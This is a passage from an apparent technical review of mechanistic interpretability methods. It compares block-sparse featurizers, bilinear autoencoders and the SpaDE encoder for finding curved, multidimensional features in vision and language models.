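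The length of z measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the value. Its individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating them together with the decoder directions leaves the output unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to each block's contributions before interpreting them.

In the image model InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found neurons and sparse autoencoder latents that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer on the same model and found that a single block stayed active for all orientations. The block's contribution contained three loops, which go round once, twice and three times as the orientation turns through 360 degrees. Together, the loops accounted for 89 per cent of the block's variance. The separate orientation latents therefore came from the autoencoder's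 design, not from separate features in the model.

Activations also take fewer bits to describe when latents are grouped into blocks. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 blocks of three latents and ten blocks are active. Listing the active blocks takes about 78 bits, while listing any 30 of 3,000 separate latents takes about 239. Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed for the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. For DINOv3, a vision model, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

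On artificial data with known manifolds, the best-matching block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of each feature's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a single latent in a TopK autoencoder. This comparison favors blocks, because a single latent cannot reconstruct a circle even when the whole autoencoder reconstructs it well.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made a fairer comparison by also grouping the autoencoder's latents after training. The data had 128 features, half of them line segments and half curved manifolds, with four present in each input. The table gives the average share of variance recovered when features occurred independently and when some tended to occur together.

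| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Individual latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped by the ValuePCA method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping after training recovered much of the difference when features were independent. It did worse when they were correlated, because features that often occur together can look like one manifold.

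Blocks do not completely prevent splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random starting points. In almost every run, most line segments, spheres, helices and tori had a single block each, but other shapes were sometimes split between two. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular dimensions of the manifold instead of adjacent bands. Changing the number of blocks did not help. With eight active blocks instead of four, every feature was split.

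Researchers reduced the splitting of features among blocks by preventing blocks with similar directions from being active together, and eventually by permanently allowing only one of them to activate. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent. In real vision models, however, most features were still split among several blocks, and the researchers had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect.

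A fixed block size can be too large for some features. A ray needs only one dimension, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that had merged as many as three straight features. Mixing block sizes could in principle have lowered the loss, but none of the four training methods they tried produced a suitable mix.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) propose a similar design for language models. The design can adjust the number of dimensions in each group, and it penalizes the sum of a matrix's singular values to discourage unnecessary dimensions. They prove that the best solution uses a single group, but only for an idealised case with one feature. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks may suit language less well than images, because representations of language may have a hierarchical or temporal structure. *Guided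 Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) says that blocks make multidimensional structure "an architectural possibility", and uses labelled objects to guide how the groups are learned.

### Bilinear autoencoders

A bilinear autoencoder replaces the linear encoder with one that multiplies pairs of linear measurements. In the basic version by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, a latent's activation is

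f(x) = (l·x)(r·x)

where l and r are learned vectors. The decoder mirrors the encoder, and the autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of entries in x instead of x itself.

Sums of such latents can respond equally to every point on a circle. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the circle's plane, then

(v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² = r²

for every point at radius r. This combined latent measures how strongly the quantity is present, and projecting x onto v₁ and v₂ gives its position on the circle. An analyst can calculate these directions from the weights alone.

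A bilinear encoder can also produce bands. On a straight line that does not pass through the origin, one measurement could equal a − 3 and the other 7 − a. Their product is positive only when a is between 3 and 7. A single ReLU latent cannot produce such a band on this line. A bilinear encoder can therefore represent a curve with one latent, but it does not have to.

Dooms and Gauderis also use a different sparsity penalty, which divides the sum of a latent's absolute activations across a batch by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is low when a few activations are much larger than the rest. Multiplying every activation by the same number does not change the ratio, so the penalty does not cause shrinkage.

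The method was tested mainly on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Of about 50 combined latents inspected, roughly half showed curved or otherwise nonlinear structure, including a rounded shape for the first digits of years. Autoencoders with different random starting points gave reconstructions more than 99 per cent similar. That measure compares the whole transformation, so it does not show that individual latents are equally stable.

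In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) extended the method by letting each latent combine a few squared measurements, which lowered the reconstruction error on language models. Autoencoders trained with different assumptions about shape learned the same overall subspace but different latents within it, so comparing dictionaries one latent at a time could still be misleading.

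A bilinear latent cannot distinguish opposite vectors, because the products of pairs of entries are the same for x and −x. This can be useful, since one bilinear latent could replace two opposed latents on the same line, but the analyst then needs the original activation to recover the sign. Computing the loss takes time proportional to the square of the number of latents. Bilinear latents have no hard cut-off, so they are rarely exactly zero, which makes them harder to compare with ordinary sparse autoencoders. In the 2025 paper, Dooms and Gauderis left steering and causal tests to future work.

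### SpaDE

SpaDE, the distance-based encoder of Hindupur and colleagues, divides a curve into better-defined tiles rather than representing all of it in one unit. Its activations sum to 1, which suits the weighted average described above.

Its penalty multiplies each activation by the squared distance between the input and that latent's prototype. This encourages the prototypes to stay close to the data, but it also rewards finer tiling. Suppose prototypes lie at spacing Δ on a straight line, and an input is a fraction t of the way from one to the next. With activations of 1 − t and t, the penalty is proportional to

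(1 − t)(tΔ)² + t((1 − t)Δ)² = t(1 − t)Δ²

The penalty averages Δ²/6, where Δ is the spacing, so halving Δ reduces the penalty to a quarter, even though the reconstruction was already exact. Unlike the common designs, SpaDE can therefore favor splitting a straight line.

Hindupur and colleagues found that SpaDE could match the number of active latents to the complexity of each concept. They tested this on five artificial clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, and found that TopK used about the same number of latents for each. On image representations from DINOv2, SpaDE's most selective latents identified some object classes perfectly. But in a simpler experiment, SpaDE divided one cluster into smaller groups, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that too much sparsity can produce latents for special cases.

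Most of the concepts studied exclude one another. When several features are present at once, their latents share a total activation of 1, so adding one feature can weaken the activations for another. The dictionary may then need separate latents for combinations of features, which would make it harder to read any one quantity from its own group of latents.
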